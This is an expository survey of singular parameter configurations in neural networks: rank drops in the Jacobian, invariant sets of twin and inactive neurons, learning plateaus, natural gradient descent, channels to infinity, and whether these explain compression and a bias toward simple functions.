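# Singular parameter configurations in neural networks: their role in training dynamics, compression and the bias toward simple functions

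## What a singular configuration is and what is claimed for it

An artificial neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Inputs pass through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function (the activation function) and passes the result to the next layer. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs match a set of examples.

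Different weights can give exactly the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves every output unchanged. At most weight settings, all the duplicates are of this kind. But if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the output. And if two neurons have identical incoming weights, one of them could do the work of both. In either case, a smaller network would compute the same function. Such a setting is typically a *singular configuration*, meaning that more weight changes than usual have no first-order effect on the function.

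A line of argument with roots in the 1990s holds that these settings slow and steer training, explain why engineers can shrink trained networks so much, and produce the preference for simple functions that networks show in practice. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) calls settings with spare neurons a "vanishing minority", because weights drawn at random land on such a setting with probability zero. But training does not draw weights at random, so the argument depends on whether training goes near these settings and what happens when it does.

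### Weights, functions and training

θ denotes the full list of weights, and f_θ denotes the function the network computes with them. The *parametrisation map* takes θ to f_θ. The *function set* is the set of all functions the network can compute as θ varies, and much of the literature calls it the neuromanifold. The *loss* L(θ) is a number that measures how badly f_θ fits the examples, for instance the average squared difference between output and target.

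Gradient descent computes the gradient ∇L, the slope of the loss L in each of the weights θ, and takes a small step downhill. As the step size shrinks towards zero, the path approaches a solution of the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), called *gradient flow*. Much of the theory studies gradient flow because it is easier to analyse. In practice, people mostly use *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) or a variant of it, which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples and so follows a noisy path. A *critical point* is a setting of the weights where ∇L is zero. It can be a minimum, a maximum, or a saddle, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Gradient flow stops at a critical point, but SGD usually keeps moving because the gradient on a single batch is rarely zero there.

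The remaining tool is the *Jacobian* J of the parametrisation map, which has one column per weight. Each column shows how the network's output changes, at every input, when that weight moves slightly. The rank of J is the number of linearly independent columns, and therefore the number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the function. A singular configuration is a weight setting where this rank is lower than at typical settings.

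The loss depends on the weights only through the function, so by the chain rule ∇L equals Jᵀ times the gradient of the loss with respect to the function, where J is the Jacobian. If J sends a direction in weight space to zero, the gradient has no component along that direction, whatever the data. *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) takes this as a first indication of an *implicit bias*, a preference among solutions that comes from the training procedure or the architecture and not from a term in the loss. Where the rank of J drops, there are more such directions, and the dynamics are more constrained. This is right, but it concerns motion at or near a singular configuration and doesn't explain why training would arrive at one.

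### Two neurons, worked in full

Take a network with one input, two hidden neurons and no biases:

f(x) = v₁ tanh(u₁x) + v₂ tanh(u₂x)

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve through the origin that levels off at −1 and 1. The four weights give four columns of the Jacobian, with sech² standing for the slope of tanh:

- ∂f/∂v₁ = tanh(u₁x)
- ∂f/∂u₁ = v₁ x sech²(u₁x)
- ∂f/∂v₂ = tanh(u₂x)
- ∂f/∂u₂ = v₂ x sech²(u₂x)

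At typical weights these are four different curves, and no one of them is a combination of the others. The rank is 4.

If v₂ = 0 and the other parameters are unchanged, the last column becomes zero and the rank falls to 3. The weight u₂ can then take any value without changing f. If instead u₂ = 0 and v₂ is non-zero, the third column is zero because tanh(0) = 0. The fourth column becomes v₂x, which is not a linear combination of the first two, so the rank is again 3, and v₂ can take any value without changing f. If both u₂ and v₂ are zero, both columns of the second neuron are zero and the rank is 2.

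When u₁ = u₂ = u and both v's are non-zero, the curve tanh(ux) appears twice, and so does x sech²(ux), once multiplied by v₁ and once by v₂. That leaves two independent columns and two directions in which moving the weights has no first-order effect on the function. Raising v₁ and lowering v₂ by the same amount leaves the function unchanged, since only the sum v₁ + v₂ matters. Moving u₁ by v₂ε and u₂ by −v₁ε changes the function at order ε², unless v₁ + v₂ = 0. So the rank can fall by more than the number of directions in which the weights can move without changing the function.

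Kohn and colleagues define the terms used here. A neuron is *inactive* if its incoming or its outgoing weights are all zero. It is *redundant* if its incoming weights equal another neuron's, or are proportional to them where the activation allows the two to be merged. A weight setting with at least one inactive or redundant neuron is a *subnetwork*. In the example, u₂ = −u₁ also makes a neuron redundant because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), and one merges the pair by subtracting the outgoing weights instead of adding them.

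Sussmann proved in 1992 that a tanh network with one hidden layer has a spare neuron in exactly four cases: a neuron has zero outgoing weight, a neuron has zero incoming weight, two neurons have equal incoming weights and biases, or two neurons have exactly opposite ones. Farrugia-Roberts builds on this theorem by removing spare neurons until none remain. The number left is the *effective width*, the smallest number of units with which the architecture can express the current function.

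In the two-neuron example, the rank falls at exactly these settings, so the singular configurations are the subnetworks. Kohn and colleagues proved that the same is true of deep networks with activation zʳ, if r is large enough relative to width and depth. They caution that it may fail for ReLU, the widely used activation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

### Four things called singular

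*Dead Directions* (2026) describes how researchers in information geometry and singular learning theory have studied the same space of weights for two decades using mostly separate vocabularies. Algebraic geometers have since added another vocabulary. As a result, the meaning of "singular" varies more between fields than that of most terms.

In singular learning theory, "singular" usually refers to the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply a model's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) calls a weight setting regular if the matrix is positive-definite there, and singular otherwise. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a network that predicts its target up to Gaussian noise, each entry of the matrix is, up to a constant, the product of two Jacobian columns averaged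 over the inputs. If the inputs are varied enough, the matrix is degenerate exactly when the columns are linearly dependent, that is, when the Jacobian's rank is below the number of weights.

That is a different threshold from the *typical rank*, which in many networks is less than the number of weights. For a single ReLU neuron, v·ReLU(ux), doubling u and halving v leaves the function unchanged. So does multiplying u and dividing v by any other positive factor. This holds at every weight setting, so J always sends some direction to zero (raising u in proportion to u and lowering v in proportion to v). Murfet and colleagues proved more generally that the Fisher matrix of a ReLU network is degenerate whenever a hidden neuron has at least one non-zero weight or bias. Every weight setting of practical interest is therefore singular in the Fisher sense, so the label can't be used to tell these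 settings apart.

A polynomial network shows how the two thresholds can differ. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons with activation z³, and one output, which has six weights in total. Each hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weights can be rescaled together without changing the network's output, so the typical rank is 6 − 2 = 4 and every setting of the weights is Fisher-singular. The rank falls to 3 if one outgoing weight is zero, and to 2 if the two neurons have proportional incoming weights. Kohn and colleagues describe all parameters as singular and those where the rank drops further as the "most singular ones". They call these points critical points of the parametrisation, a term easily confused with critical points of the loss. The tanh example does not allow this rescaling, so its typical rank equals its number of weights and the two thresholds agree.

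A deep, narrow ReLU network has no single typical rank for a singular configuration to drop below. For example, a neuron in the second hidden layer with negative incoming weights and a negative bias never switches on, because its inputs come from other ReLUs and are never negative. Small changes to its weights leave it off, so it contributes nothing throughout a region of positive volume in weight space, even though none of its weights is zero. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) shows that the number of directions in which the function can vary differs from place to place in weight space. In experiments on freshly initialised networks, *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) found that the chance of having only the permutation and scaling symmetries falls towards zero as depth grows, and rises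 towards one as width and input dimension grow.

"Singular" can also describe a *degenerate minimum of the loss*, which depends on the data. Suppose the target in the tanh example is a two-neuron function with typical weights. Then exactly eight weight settings fit it perfectly (two orders of the neurons times four choices of sign), and each is an isolated minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. Now suppose the target is a single neuron, a·tanh(bx). If the first neuron has u₁ = b and v₁ = a, the fit is perfect along the lines v₂ = 0 and u₂ = 0. It is also perfect wherever u₁ = u₂ = b and v₁ + v₂ = a. These lines cross, for instance at u₂ = v₂ = 0, and the set of solutions is not a smooth curve at a crossing. The same network therefore has degenerate minima for one target and none for the other, whereas the rank of the Jacobian at a given weight setting does not depend on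 the target. Murfet and colleagues show that at a perfect fit the curvature matrix of the loss reduces to the same averaged products of Jacobian columns, so the Fisher and degenerate-minimum senses agree there, though they can differ elsewhere.

Algebraic geometers call a *function* singular when the function set has a corner, cusp or self-intersection at that function. In *Learning on a Razor's Edge*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025) call this notion and the Fisher one "different and incomparable" and give examples of each occurring without the other.

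### Why twins stay twins

Only some singular configurations confine training. An *invariant set* is a set of weight settings that training never leaves once it is exactly inside. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) defines it for SGD by requiring that the weights stay in the set for every learning rate, batch size and sequence of batches. The paper calls singular regions a "similar (but different)" concept.

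The basic invariant sets come from symmetry. Let S be the operation that swaps two neurons of a layer along with all their weights. The network computes the same function after the swap, so the loss satisfies L(Sθ) = L(θ) for every θ. Differentiating both sides gives S∇L(Sθ) = ∇L(θ). If the two neurons have the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, then Sθ = θ, and the equation becomes S∇L(θ) = ∇L(θ). The gradients for the two neurons are therefore equal, so each step moves both by the same amount and they remain identical. The loss on any single example has the same symmetry, so the noise of SGD cannot separate them either.

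A similar argument covers a neuron with all its weights at zero. For an odd activation such as tanh, flipping the sign of both the incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. The flip also leaves a neuron at zero unchanged, so its gradient must equal minus itself and is therefore zero. The gradient is also zero for other smooth activations that pass through the origin, because the derivative with respect to the outgoing weight is proportional to the neuron's output, the derivative with respect to the incoming weight is proportional to the outgoing weight, and both the output and the outgoing weight are zero. With a logistic activation, whose value at zero is one half, the outgoing weight would start to change immediately.

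Chen and colleagues count 512 invariant sets of the dead-neuron kind in a hidden layer of 512 neurons, and 130,816 of the twin kind, one for each pair of neurons. Activation functions with more symmetry have larger invariant sets. For example, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) show in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* that two ReLU neurons stay proportional under gradient flow if all of one neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are the same positive multiple of the other's.

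In the example, the rank of the Jacobian is a poor guide to whether training stays at a configuration. The table assumes that all other weights are non-zero and that the fit still has errors, with no special pattern to them.

| Weights | Rank | Effect of a training step |
|---|---|---|
| Typical values | 4 | All four weights move |
| v₂ = 0, u₂ ≠ 0 | 3 | v₂ leaves zero |
| u₂ = 0, v₂ ≠ 0 | 3 | u₂ leaves zero |
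| u₂ = v₂ = 0 | 2 | Both stay at zero |
| u₁ = u₂, v₁ ≠ v₂ | 2 | u₁ and u₂ separate |
| u₁ = u₂, v₁ = v₂ | 2 | The neurons stay identical |

A neuron can be inactive by the definition above and still come into use at the first training step, as an example of the second row shows. Let u₁ = v₁ = 1, u₂ = 2 and v₂ = 0. The only training example is x = 1 with target 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The output is tanh(1) ≈ 0.76, so the error is about −0.24. The slope of the loss in u₂ is exactly zero, as the missing column of the Jacobian requires, but the slope in v₂ is the error times tanh(2), about −0.23. One step at learning rate 0.1 therefore takes v₂ to 0.023, which brings the second neuron into use.

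Whether a point is critical is a separate question from whether it is singular or invariant. With u₂ = v₂ = 0, the network is inside an invariant set, but the first neuron's weights can still change, so the point need not be critical. If the first neuron is at the best one-neuron fit, splitting it into two neurons with u₁ = u₂ and any v₁ and v₂ that add up to the old outgoing weight always gives a critical point. Zhang and colleagues trace this construction to Fukumizu and Amari in 2000. Gradient flow stays at such a point, but SGD generally leaves it when v₁ ≠ v₂, because a single batch changes u₁ and u₂ by different amounts. A perfect fit with four typical weights is critical and invariant but not singular.

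### The three claims

The *optimisation claim* is that singular configurations slow gradient descent and steer its path. In a modern version from Zhang and colleagues, the loss alternates between long plateaus and sudden drops because training moves near an invariant set, approaches a saddle, then switches to another invariant set with more effective units. A plateau alone is weak evidence for this because a loss curve can flatten for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues also note that the same architectures can train smoothly from a different initialisation. Better evidence would show that the weights are near an identified singular configuration during the plateau, and that changing their initial distance from it changes the plateau's length as predicted.

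The *compression claim* is that engineers can shrink trained networks because training leaves them at or near subnetworks. Testing this requires measuring how far the final weights lie from the nearest subnetwork and comparing the result with untrained networks of the same size. Successful pruning alone is not enough evidence, because further training often lets the remaining neurons make up for a deleted one with little harm to performance, even when the original weights were far from any setting with a spare neuron.

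Kohn and colleagues state the *simplicity claim* when they offer their theorem as an explanation of why deep networks "converge toward simpler functions". This claim requires more than the other two. Training must arrive at subnetworks, it must do so because of the singularity and not merely because a simple function fits the data, and having few units must be a fair measure of simplicity. The number of units can be a poor measure, because a single tanh neuron with incoming weight 1,000 produces almost a sudden jump, while a network with many neurons can produce something close to a straight line. The most direct test of the claim is to remove the singular configurations from the architecture, or keep training away from them, and see whether the preference for simple functions remains.

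Much of the disagreement over these claims comes from confusing three relations between a training path and a singular set. The first is that training may *slow down* near the set. In the example, the slope in u₂ is proportional to v₂, so at v₂ = 0.001 the weight u₂ moves a thousand times more slowly than it would at v₂ = 1 with the same error. This slowing occurs whether the path is moving toward the set or away from it.

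Training may also *pass by* a singular configuration without settling there. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues report, networks stay for a while near a saddle where one unit could compute the same function, then settle on a solution that needs two. This temporary simplicity can explain a simple final network only if training stops early, or if fitting the data takes no more units than the network already uses at that point.

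Training may also end on the set, or so close to it that the spare neurons can be removed without hurting performance. Gradient flow ends at a saddle only from exceptional starting points. Shahverdi and colleagues prove that certain subnetworks contain critical points for a non-negligible range of targets, but they leave open whether these are minima, which attract nearby gradient-flow paths, or saddles, which most nearby paths leave. There are two other proposed routes to the set. Chen and colleagues argue that the noise of SGD can draw the weights into an invariant set even where the loss has a saddle or a maximum. In singular learning theory, the explanation is volume, measured by a learning coefficient that is lower where near-perfect solutions fill more of weight space. For the optimisation claim, it would be enough for training to slow down near the set or pass by it, but the compression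 claim is about the final weights, and so is the simplicity claim when training runs to completion.

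## Why training slows down near redundant neurons

The oldest support for the optimisation claim comes from splitting one neuron of a trained small network into two neurons with the same incoming weights. If the original outgoing weight was v, the new neurons get outgoing weights γv and (1−γ)v. The larger network computes the same function for every γ, including negative values and values above 1, and its weights trace a straight line as γ varies. In *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (1999, journal version 2000), Fukumizu and Amari proved that every point on this line is a critical point of the larger network's loss.

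### Why the whole line is critical

Let xₙ be the input of training example n, with a constant 1 appended so that the bias counts as one more weight. Let eₙ be the slope of the loss in the network's output on that example. For half the squared error, eₙ is simply the output minus the target. The neuron has incoming weights u and computes φ(u·xₙ), where φ is the activation function. At a critical point of the small network, the slopes in v and in u are both zero:

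- Σ eₙ φ(u·xₙ) = 0
- v Σ eₙ φ′(u·xₙ) xₙ = 0

Adding the twin doesn't change the function, so the errors eₙ stay the same. The slope in either twin's outgoing weight is the first sum, which is zero. The slope in a twin's incoming weights is the second expression with γv or (1−γ)v in place of v. Since v is non-zero, the sum it multiplies must be zero, so this slope is zero for any γ. The inputs and errors for the other neurons are also unchanged, so their slopes are still zero.

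This works for any data and for any differentiable activation and loss. But twin neurons produce a critical point only if merging them gives a critical point of the smaller network.

### Minima on one stretch, saddles on another

Whether training can get stuck on the line depends on what happens to the loss when the twins separate. Let δ be the gap between their incoming weights, and move them apart in a way that keeps their weighted average at u:

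u₁ = u + (1−γ)δ and u₂ = u − γδ

To first order the two changes cancel in the output. To second order the output on input x changes by ½γ(1−γ)·v·φ″(u·x)(δ·x)². Multiplying by the errors and summing over the examples gives the change in the loss:

ΔL ≈ ½ γ(1−γ) δᵀAδ, where A = v Σ eₙ φ″(u·xₙ) xₙxₙᵀ

The matrix A is the same everywhere on the line. Only the factor γ(1−γ) varies, and it is positive when γ is between 0 and 1 and negative outside that range. Fukumizu and Amari's theorem follows if the small network is at a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction.

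| Matrix A | γ between 0 and 1 | γ below 0 or above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive definite | Local minima | Saddles |
| Negative definite | Saddles | Local minima |
| Eigenvalues of both signs | Saddles | Saddles |

The points γ = 0 and γ = 1 are saddles in every row. So the same function can be a local minimum at γ = 0.5 and a saddle at γ = 1.5.

With a single input and no bias, A is a single number, and unless it is zero, some stretch of the line consists of local minima. Fukumizu and Amari tested this with two logistic neurons and the target 2φ(x) − φ(4x) plus a little noise. The best single neuron had u = 0.475 and v = 0.984, which gave A = 1.910, so the points on the line with γ between 0 and 1 should be local minima. They sampled a million points close to the one at γ = ½, and all of them had a higher loss than it did.

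More inputs give A more eigenvalues, all of which must have the same sign for a stretch of minima to exist. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) ran gradient flow to convergence on a two-input regression problem, using networks of one to five hidden neurons and up to 1,600 random starts per network size. Without biases, between 10% and 30% of runs ended on a stretch of minima, with exact twin neurons. After they added biases, which enlarge A from 2×2 to 3×3, almost none did.

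When a network has several outputs, the critical line usually contains no local minima. The twins' outgoing weights are then vectors, and any two vectors that add up to the original leave the function unchanged. But the slopes in the incoming weights are guaranteed to be zero only if both vectors are multiples of the original. So right next to each point on the critical line there are usually settings with the same loss and a non-zero slope, and a small step downhill from one of these gives a lower loss. A point with such neighbours can't be a local minimum. Fukumizu and Amari used the same argument to show that adding an inactive neuron, whose outgoing weight and incoming weights (other than the bias) are zero, always gives a saddle.

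### How the plateau arises

In most networks, then, the line is a saddle, and training leaves it slowly. Near the line, we can describe the twins by their average incoming weights, their total outgoing weight, the gap δ and the share γ. The average and the total are the weights of the merged neuron, and gradient descent adjusts them at ordinary speed. The gap and the share affect the loss only through the formula for ΔL. Differentiating it shows that the gap changes at a speed proportional to its own size, and the share at a speed proportional to the square of the gap. If the gap is a thousand times smaller, it changes a thousand times more slowly, and the share changes a million times more slowly.

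Where the line is a saddle, the gap therefore grows exponentially in the escape direction. If the growth rate is r and the starting gap is δ₀, the gap takes about ln(1/δ₀)/r to reach order 1. The drop in loss is proportional to the square of the gap, so when the gap is a tenth of its final size, the loss has fallen by only about a hundredth of the full drop. The loss curve looks flat for most of the escape and then falls suddenly, although the weights move away from the line throughout.

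Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006), in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, worked out these speeds explicitly for a statistical model with the same kind of singularity, a mixture of two bell curves. Let d be the distance between the two curves, s the share of the first, and η the learning rate. For small d, the average motion is

- d′ = η k s(1−s) d
- s′ = ½ η k (1−2s) d²

Here k = s\*(1−s\*)d\*² depends on the true values s\* and d\* that generated the data. In simulations with d\* = 0.75 and s\* = 0.7, the parameters quickly reached a curve on which the mixture has the right variance, then moved slowly along it until the asymmetry was also right.

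When d\* = 0, the data come from a single bell curve and the constant k vanishes. The next term in the expansion gives d′ = −η s²(1−s)² d³, so the distance shrinks only like 1/√t, and making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as long. Training converges to the singular set in this case, because the data require only one component. Wei and co-authors studied such dynamics for layered networks in 2008, and Cousseau, Ozeki and Amari, in *Dynamics of learning in multilayer perceptrons near singularities*, analysed the case where the target itself lies on the singular set.

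All this describes motion that starts near the line. Fukumizu and Amari also started there in their demonstration, placing a three-neuron network close to one of the local minima. They updated it on one example at a time and saw a plateau of about 50,000 passes through the data before the error dropped. That shows such a line can cause a plateau, but not that ordinary training comes near one. Simulations by Inoue, Park and Okada in 2003, described by Amari and colleagues, are better evidence that it does. In a network with two hidden neurons, the two sets of incoming weights first approached each other as both headed for the best single-neuron solution. They stayed close for a while and then separated.

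### How a line can attract and then repel

If A is positive definite, the segment between γ = 0 and γ = 1 attracts all nearby weights. Gradient flow that reaches this segment stops there permanently, leaving a suboptimal network with a redundant neuron. Training on one example at a time keeps the weights moving, and γ wanders because the loss is constant along the line. Once γ passes 0 or 1, the weights are at saddle points and the duplicate neurons separate.

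Amari and colleagues identify this as a Milnor attractor, a set that draws in a positive volume of starting points even though some points right beside it lead away. They add that a larger learning rate may not solve the problem, because weights that jump off the line may fall back onto it.

In this account, noise lets the weights escape, but it can also trap them. Sato, Tsutsui and Fujiwara (2020) analysed stochastic gradient descent in Fukumizu and Amari's model and found that noise makes some regions of the singular set attract the weights. The resulting plateau made learning much slower than it was under gradient descent without noise.

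### Natural gradient descent

Ordinary gradient descent measures the size of a step by how far the weights move. Near a redundant pair this is a poor measure, since a large change in the gap or the share may barely alter the function. In 1998 Amari proposed *natural gradient descent*, which measures a step by how much the model's predictions change. The update is

θ ← θ − η G⁻¹∇L

where G is the Fisher information matrix. Multiplying by its inverse lengthens the step in directions where the predictions respond weakly, and these are the directions in which ordinary descent stalls.

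The effect is easiest to see in a single neuron, v·φ(x₁cos α + x₂sin α + b), whose incoming weights have length 1 and direction α. As v goes to zero, the direction stops affecting the output. The slope of the loss in α is proportional to v, and the matching entry of G is proportional to v². Natural gradient descent divides the slope by this entry, so it turns the neuron at a speed proportional to 1/v. If the errors are similar, lowering v from 1 to 0.01 makes ordinary descent turn the neuron about a hundred times slower and natural gradient descent about a hundred times faster.

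Amari and colleagues ran both methods on this neuron, with true values v = 1 and α = 0. The run whose loss they plotted started at v = 1.5 and α = 150°, so the neuron pointed nearly opposite to the true direction. Such a neuron can reduce the loss quickly by shrinking its output, but this moves it towards v = 0, where its direction changes most slowly. Ordinary gradient descent took this path and produced a clear plateau, while natural gradient descent produced none. They found the same difference with the bell-curve mixture.

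Exactly on the singular set, G has no inverse. In the affected direction, the slope is zero and the inverse is infinite, so the update is zero times infinity, which is undefined. Amari and colleagues look instead at nearby points, where the product grows without limit and drives the weights away, but this does not define the update on the set itself. A common fix is to add a small constant c to the diagonal of G before inverting. In the one-neuron example, the turning speed then becomes proportional to v/(v² + c), which falls back to zero once v is well below √c, so the plateau returns in a smaller region.

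The other difficulty is computing G, which has a row and a column for every weight and depends on the distribution of the inputs, which is usually unknown. An adaptive version keeps a running estimate of G⁻¹, updated with its own learning rate. Inoue and co-authors found that it works well only if the ratio between this rate and the learning rate for the weights stays within a suitable range. Fukumizu and Amari also left open whether saddles of this kind are the only cause of plateaus. A method that repels weights from these saddles can't be expected to prevent plateaus that have another cause.

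### Why some data produce plateaus and others do not

The theory applies to every dataset, but by the late 2010s people training networks in practice seldom reported plateaus. Yoshida and Okada (2020), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, investigated whether the inputs explained this. They trained a network with two hidden neurons separately on inputs from IRIS, a small table of flower measurements, and MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. In both cases, a second network generated the targets. Plateaus were conspicuous with IRIS but not with MNIST.

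To find out why, they used a method from statistical physics. When the number of inputs is very large, a few averages, such as the overlap between the weights of two neurons, are enough to describe the learning. They derived equations for these averages and found that the equations depend on the inputs only through the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, which measure how much the inputs vary along each independent direction. They then solved the equations for two hidden neurons, with all outgoing weights fixed at 1.

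When all the eigenvalues were equal, making them smaller made the plateau longer but also lower, and so harder to see. The plateau's length grew faster than in inverse proportion to the eigenvalue, whereas a network without a nonlinear activation would slow down exactly in inverse proportion. Spreading the eigenvalues apart while keeping their average at 1 made the plateau shorter.

The average eigenvalue is about 15.9 for IRIS and 0.112 for MNIST. Yoshida and Okada point out that the MNIST curves could therefore have either no plateau or a very long one at a loss too low to notice. So the absence of a visible plateau is weak evidence that training avoided singular configurations.

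Their equations also provide a test of the mechanism. A network that starts in a perfectly symmetric state can never break the symmetry between its two neurons. Random initial weights are slightly off this state, by an amount that shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Increasing the number of inputs from 10⁵ to 10⁷ made the typical offset ten times smaller and the plateau slightly longer. Exponential escape predicts such a modest change, because the waiting time depends only on the logarithm of the starting offset. The outgoing weights were fixed, so the slow growth of the difference between the neurons was enough to produce these plateaus without any wandering along a line of shares.

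### Channels to infinity

Martinelli and colleagues also studied where gradient flow goes after it leaves a line of saddles. Some paths ended at ordinary minima. Others entered what they call a *channel to infinity*, along which the incoming weights of two neurons become increasingly similar while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The loss keeps falling along the channel, but extremely slowly.

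At first sight the two large contributions should cancel and leave a redundant pair. They don't cancel completely. Let w be the average of the incoming weights, ε half the distance between them, and Δ the direction from one to the other. Write the outgoing weights as c/2 + s/(2ε) and c/2 − s/(2ε). With c = 0, s = 1 and ε = 0.01, for example, they are 50 and −50. The difference between two nearly equal activations, divided by the distance between their incoming weights, approaches a derivative as ε shrinks, so the pair's joint output approaches

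c·φ(w·x) + s(Δ·x)·φ′(w·x)

The second term is a *gated linear unit*, a linear function of the input, Δ·x, multiplied by a gate, φ′(w·x), that also depends on the input. For the softplus activation, log(1 + eᶻ), the gate is the logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. No single neuron of the original kind computes such a function. Merging the pair into one neuron with outgoing weight c would delete the second term and could make the fit much worse. Two neurons with nearly identical incoming weights may therefore both be needed, and a search for redundant neurons has to compare their outgoing weights as well.

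Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 small networks from standard random initialisations, with biases and smooth activations, to find out how often training enters a channel. They counted a run as entering a channel if the norm of the weights exceeded 1,000, two sets of incoming weights pointed in almost the same direction, and more than 90% of the movement late in training involved only the weights that form the channel. The probability varied with the architecture and the dataset, but it was substantial on every dataset and higher when the target function was rougher. In networks with up to three hidden layers, channels appeared in every layer. The final losses in channels were about the same as at ordinary minima.

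In practice a channel looks like a flat minimum at finite weights. If the outgoing weights grow tenfold, the slope along the channel becomes about a thousand times smaller, and the curvature in the steepest direction across it becomes a hundred times larger. Gradient descent with learning rate η is stable only up to a curvature of about 2/η, so it stalls near the entrance, at an ε roughly proportional to √η. Even with differential-equation solvers, Martinelli and colleagues never got 1/ε beyond a few hundred, so they tested for a minimum at infinity by repeatedly halving ε and letting the other weights readjust. The loss kept falling, as predicted.

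An example with two neurons and four weights contains all the structures described so far. Its loss landscape has a stretch of local minima where the two neurons are exact twins, and two channels to infinity. The best fit lies at the end of one of these channels. How often channels occur in large models is still unknown.

### Speed and route

The natural gradient results are good evidence that this mechanism affects how fast training proceeds more than where it ends. Natural gradient descent keeps the same loss, network and singular configurations, and changes only how each step depends on the slope. In these small models, the plateau disappeared and the weights still reached the correct solution. If training generally had to end at singular configurations, changing the steps would not be enough to get past them.

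Training does end on the twin line in some special cases. In the bias-free networks of Martinelli and colleagues, the line contained stretches of true minima, and adding biases removed nearly all of them. In the mixture with d\* = 0, the data needed only one component, so a simple answer was also the correct one. Neither case shows a general preference for fewer neurons. Such a preference can't be inferred from the weights alone, because training in the channels brings two sets of incoming weights together and the pair still ends up computing more than one neuron can.

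Plateaus also occur without plain copies of a neuron. In the runs where Zhang and colleagues observed successive plateaus, training visited saddles with inactive, proportional or linearly dependent neurons rather than plain copies. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, studied the plateau at the start of training, when the weights are small and every neuron is nearly inactive. If two layers start at a small scale ε, the escape time grows like log(1/ε), much as it does for twins. With three such layers it grows like 1/ε, and with four like 1/ε². These plateaus also come from starting near a singular configuration, and gradient flow leaves them too. Whether it then settles on a small network depends on what the data require and on the path it takes afterward.

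## How networks learn by adding one unit at a time

When training starts from very small weights, the loss often falls in steps, and after each step the network computes a slightly more complicated function. The clearest example is a network without a nonlinear activation, because its gradient-flow equations can be solved exactly for suitable initial weights.

### A linear network with two modes

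A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix and then by another, f(x) = W₂W₁x. Training fits the product W₂W₁ to a target matrix. Any matrix is a sum of *modes*. Each mode takes the part of the input that lies along one direction, multiplies it by a positive number s, the singular value, and sends the result out along one output direction. The number of modes is the rank of the matrix. The network needs one hidden neuron per mode, so its effective width is the rank of W₂W₁.

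Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and that the starting weights already line up with the modes of the target. Each mode then develops on its own. Let a and b be the strengths of the two layers along one mode, so that the network's version of the mode has strength w = ab. Gradient flow on half the squared error gives da/dt = (s − w)b and db/dt = (s − w)a. If a and b start equal they stay equal, and

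dw/dt = 2(s − w)w

This is the logistic equation. While w is small it grows like e^(2st), and it levels off as it approaches s. It reaches s/2 at time ln(s/w(0) − 1)/(2s). For a target with singular values 3 and 1, the half-learning times are:

| Starting value w(0) | Mode with s = 3 | Mode with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.72 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 1.10 |

From the smaller start, the strong mode reaches 90% of its final value at about t = 2.1, when the weak mode is still below 1%. By then the loss has fallen from 5 to just over 0.5, and it stays near 0.5 until the weak mode emerges. From the larger start, the weak mode is already 42% learned when the strong one reaches 90%, so the loss falls in one continuous descent instead of two distinct stages.

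Starting from a smaller w(0) widens the gap between the stages, but only slowly. Each tenfold reduction in w(0) adds about 0.77 to the time between the points when the two modes are half learned, while each mode still takes as long to rise from 10% to 90%.

With two inputs and two outputs, the rank of the Jacobian is 0 when all weights are zero, 3 when both weight matrices have rank one, and 4 when both have rank two. So training starts near the most singular point, passes near a less singular one, and ends at a nonsingular one.

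Zhang and colleagues trace the aligned start to Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli in 2014, who assumed the alignment rather than deriving it from random weights. Explaining ordinary training runs requires showing that random weights come close to alignment by themselves, and that something similar happens in nonlinear networks.

### How the saddles connect

Splitting a neuron turns a critical point of a small network into critical points of a larger one, whatever the activation. Zhang and colleagues found further constructions that work for particular activations. If multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, as with ReLU, the new unit can have a rescaled copy of the original's incoming weights. For example, a ReLU unit with incoming weights u and outgoing weight v can become one unit with weights u and v/2 and another with weights 2u and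 v/4. The function is unchanged and the gradient is still zero. If the units are linear, the added unit's weights can be combinations of all the existing units' weights, provided the old outgoing weights change to compensate.

These constructions work in any layer of a deep network. They also apply to convolutional networks, where a unit is a small filter that slides across an image, and to attention layers, where a unit is an attention head. An attention head computes how much each part of the input draws on the others.

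The invariant sets grow in the same way. In a linear layer, if one unit's complete list of weights is a combination of the other units' lists, gradient flow preserves that relation. Units that all share one pattern of weights therefore continue to share a single pattern.

When a network is at a saddle with effective width h, a small change to its weights can break exactly one of these relations. Gradient flow then stays on an invariant set of effective width h + 1. If it converges, it ends at a critical point of a network with h + 1 units, which is usually another saddle of the full network. Repeating this step gives a path from saddle to saddle, with the effective width increasing by one each time.

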